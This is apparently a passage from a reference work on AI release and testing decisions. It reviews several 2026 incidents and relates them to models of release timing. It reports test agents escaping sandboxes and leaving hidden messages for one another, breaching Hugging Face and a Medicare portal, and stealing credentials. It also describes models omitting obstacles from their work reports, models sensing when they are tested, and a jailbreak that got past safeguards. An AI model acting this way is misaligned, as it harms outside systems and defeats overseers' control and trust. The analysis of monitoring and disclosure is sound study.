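Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The same underlying model powers Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models, which required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it cut off access for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

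Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent the model a greeting every minute that evening. It received an answer just before 18:58 Pacific time and, a minute later, an error message recommending an older Claude model.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only led the model to do routine defensive work, which the safeguards block as a margin of safety.

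That judgment comes from Anthropic, which was losing sales. The company adds that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The government still had some reason for caution, because only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The 99 percent figure applies only to the reported technique, and altered versions may get through more often, as Peng and colleagues found with other attacks.

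The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, about 18 days after the cutoff. Customers had used the model for three days before losing it. Training a filter takes much less than 18 days, and Sangfor trains one in a day. Most of the delay probably came from reviewing the evidence and agreeing on what would be enough. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

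There was no agreed measure of how serious the bypass was. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first criterion. A shared scale could shorten the next dispute, provided someone other than the developer does the scoring.

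### WizardLM-2

A team at Microsoft Research Asia published the weights of the model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and deleted them within hours. In a post reproduced by Android Authority (2024), the team apologized for having "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic language. Slashdot's *Microsoft takes down AI model published by Beijing-based researchers* relays a report that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication.

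Before Microsoft deleted the model, several people had downloaded its weights and reposted them on GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concludes that nobody can now remove the model from the internet. Microsoft declined to comment.

The deletion also drew attention to the model. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes a surge of interest from people who assumed the model was toxic. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, kept offering it under another name.

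OctoAI then had a testing firm, Vijil, run its own toxicity test on 9,900 prompts. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, compared with 89.46 for the model Microsoft had built it from. OctoAI also lists a total of 92.93 for an older model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, but the nine category scores printed for that model average 98.5, so WizardLM-2 did about as well as the older model. Its weakest result was 96 percent on attacks designed to provoke it, where it failed two of only 50 prompts.

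OctoAI was selling access to the model it tested, so it had an interest in a good result, but its results still suggest that the skipped toxicity test would have found little. Microsoft was lucky, because it learned whether the model was toxic only after it had lost control of the copies.

WizardLM-2 shows how quickly a developer can incur the one-time cost that Commey attributes to open weights. It took only a few hours, even though the publisher was one of the world's largest software companies and acted the same day.

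### OpenAI's test agents at Hugging Face

Models of software release timing count harm from the day of release, but AI systems can also cause harm during testing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. They worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct connection to the internet, and could request software packages only through a program called Artifactory. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had left out the filters that protect its public products in order to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

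Agents found faults in Artifactory that let them reach the internet and leave messages for one another, and they used both to look for answers. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports the findings of METR, an independent research institute. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face directly.

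Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the alert of 27 June comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents in Artifactory |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet. An internal team sees such access, and an agent using the message board, around this time |
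| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff on call let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity brings Artifactory down. Security staff rebuild it, which erases the message board |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by another route and set up a new board |
| 11–12 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers and collect credentials |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
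| 19–20 July | An alarm at OpenAI leads its staff to the agents and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models carried out the attack |

People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem eight weeks before the company understood it, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board. They therefore repaired what looked like an ordinary security fault, and the repair lasted less than a day.

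Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its own AI-based monitoring flagged the intrusion, which had spread over a weekend, and that it used AI models to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions. It started with hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code, which slowed its response in the middle of the attack. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

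Hugging Face fixed the faults that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and advised its users to replace theirs. By then, the agents had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. GPT-5.6 Sol agents had also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Replacing the credentials made the stolen ones useless but could not undo the copying. The agents also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets and used four accounts on other companies' services.

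The attack did not improve any scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer to their task, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and thought the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93 percent came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Training had probably made the problem worse, because some agents had earned rewards for getting around broken tools in unintended ways.

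OpenAI switched off the prototype, encrypted it and closed it to researchers. The company now requires automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests where a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools. When a severe alarm goes off, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This may be somewhat optimistic, because the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from the same incident. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT can make such break-ins over 100 times less likely, so in this respect its paying customers were safer from these models than companies that had never dealt with it.

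Roy and Bagchi's model counts the cost of running each week of testing, but not any harm the tests do. Suppose each week of testing also did 50 in damage to outsiders, equal to the test team's weekly cost in the worked example. If the seller had to pay for that damage too, it would stop testing when 50 faults remained instead of 25. By this reference's calculation, testing would end in week 29.6 instead of 34.7, and the release date would move from week 16.7 to 16.2. When tests are dangerous, the optimum in the model is therefore less testing and an earlier release, because the model does not include the option of making tests safer. For AI models, better isolation and monitoring during tests would make more sense.

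### The Medicare portal

Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into an Australian government website three weeks earlier without anyone knowing. The website is a portal where the agency Services Australia publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister presented to parliament on 23 November 2026.

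Early on 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent was researching medical spending in a test run without the usual safeguards. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server and retrieved both public and non-public data.

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it, by 12 August | up to 54 days |
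| From that record until OpenAI's email to the agency on 10 September | at least 29 days |
| From the email until the agency took the portal offline on 15 September | 5 days |

The agency needed only 5 of the 88 days, even though the email went to a public tip inbox and nobody read it until the next afternoon. Anyone else who found the same weakness could have exploited it during the other 83 days.

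The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach while searching its records after the Hugging Face attack. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited to inform those affected because it wanted to understand the facts first. He apologized and said that it would now do so at once, even with partial information. For comparison, the Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers 24 hours to issue an early warning.

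OpenAI had announced its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after making the connection. By then the attack was public and the victim was looking for the culprit, whereas the Australian agency suspected nothing. Arora, Krishnan and their coauthors found that software sellers similarly patched faults sooner once others knew of them. Two incidents are weak evidence, and OpenAI was working through a long list of cases by August, but the difference fits the earlier study's finding.

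The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. Neither OpenAI nor the agency found evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the agency rated the impact as low. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nevertheless called the situation unacceptable and wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

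Looking for such cases is expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that in October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records with some 7,000 specialized processors. When an agent works unsupervised on other people's computers, there may be no user to notice a problem, and the developer has to pay for the search.

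The case also involved two faults. Services Australia had to repair its portal, and OpenAI had to change a model that would break into a server to finish a research task. Repairing the portal did not protect other websites that the model might visit.

### Astra: limited release and a cancelled one

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, at first only for customers in a program called Daybreak. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that it was the company's first model with critical cybersecurity capability, a level above the "High" capability OpenAI had tested gpt-oss for. The launch resembled the early window in Commey's model, except that the later stage was a hosted service that OpenAI could still close.

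*Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* explains that OpenAI's model can also refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as a possible high risk. This let OpenAI restrict those users without refusing the same requests from everyone. The method depends on flagging the right people, but a security researcher and an attacker often ask for the same things.

The same overview says that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI called off the release of Astra's planned successor after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. The company said that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model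 After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Either the update had lost some of the earlier gain or OpenAI had raised its standard after a summer of break-ins.

The developer of a hosted model can switch it off after release, but as in the two-period example, that helps only if the harm stops too. An agent that exceeds its authority can copy a company's files or break into a server, and switching it off afterwards does not undo either. Releasing a hosted model with this kind of fault therefore needs nearly as much caution as releasing open weights.

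OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after a delay of nearly two months, together with a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks at lower cost. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models for a time, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter article by thezvi, quotes the system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model. Both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 for two reasons, one of them a similar problem. GPT-6.2 may still have improved on GPT-6.1, since the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI released it knowing that it was worse in this respect than the model customers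 already had.

OpenAI did address another fault before release. It found that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well than earlier ones and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests, which thezvi considers a partial fix. In the system card, OpenAI also reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra can tell when someone is testing it. If a model behaves better during tests than in use, extra weeks of testing find fewer faults. λ in the testing formula is then lower than the developer thinks, and delaying release improves safety less than expected.

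### The cases and the five conditions

The entries in this table are this reference's judgments. For the two break-ins, the third column covers both the agent and the systems it entered.

| Case | Failures noticed? | Sound, cheap fix? | Fix reaches the copies? | Harm small or reparable? | Does whoever sets the date bear the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Yes, within days, after tests had missed the fault | Yes, a rollback | Yes, in about 24 hours | Unknown. Advice already given remains | Partly, through its reputation |
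| Claude Fable 5 | Yes, by another company's researchers | Mostly, but the filter stops more harmless requests | Yes | Probably, on Anthropic's account | Largely, through lost sales, though customers lost access too |
| WizardLM-2 | The team noticed the skipped test within hours | Not needed, judging by the later test | No | Apparently, by luck | Hardly at all |
| Hugging Face attack | Early signs led to no action, and the victim noticed first | No, the first repair lasted less than a day | Yes, once each company knew what to repair | Partly. Copied data cannot be made private again | Partly. Hugging Face had its own cleanup to do |
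| Medicare portal | Only in a later search of records | Yes for the portal, uncertain for the model | Yes, after 88 days | Apparently small | Partly, through the search and loss of trust |
| GPT-6 Astra | Partly. Misuse can look like honest work | Partly, through stricter refusals | Yes | Depends on the misuse | Partly |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, before release | Not in time for October | No public copies existed | Yes, as far as the public release goes | Yes, through the delay |

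### Which cases become public

Each of these cases had witnesses outside the developer's control or became impossible to hide. Millions of people talked to the flattering version of GPT-4o. Outsiders noticed that WizardLM-2 had vanished from its download page, and a government order cut off customers' access to Fable 5 while they were using it. Hugging Face announced the attack on its servers before it knew who was responsible. The Medicare breach came to light only because the first attack led OpenAI to search its records, and Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might otherwise never have been discovered.

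Failures that no one outside the company witnesses mostly stay unknown. A developer who drops a model before announcing it, for instance, has no reason to explain why. A company may also know about a failure and not disclose it. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI publicly discussed one case of unintended behavior only after Reuters had written about it. OpenAI then said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases.

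Published cases make detection look faster than it is because they leave out failures that nobody noticed. If developers noticed half of all failures within a week and never noticed the rest, every case on record would show detection within a week. The average would be wrong, and nobody could calculate from the record by how much.

The record also omits successful quick repairs, because a filter that blocks a new jailbreak within a day gets no press coverage. The published cases probably exaggerate the damage a typical fault does and understate the number of faults.

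Publicity about one case tends to lead to reports of others. Axios reported that within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also broken into real systems during tests. The cluster of reports in the summer of 2026 may be due to more searching as well as more break-ins. By October, OpenAI had notified over 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents. Probably few of those incidents have a public account as detailed as the one from Canberra.
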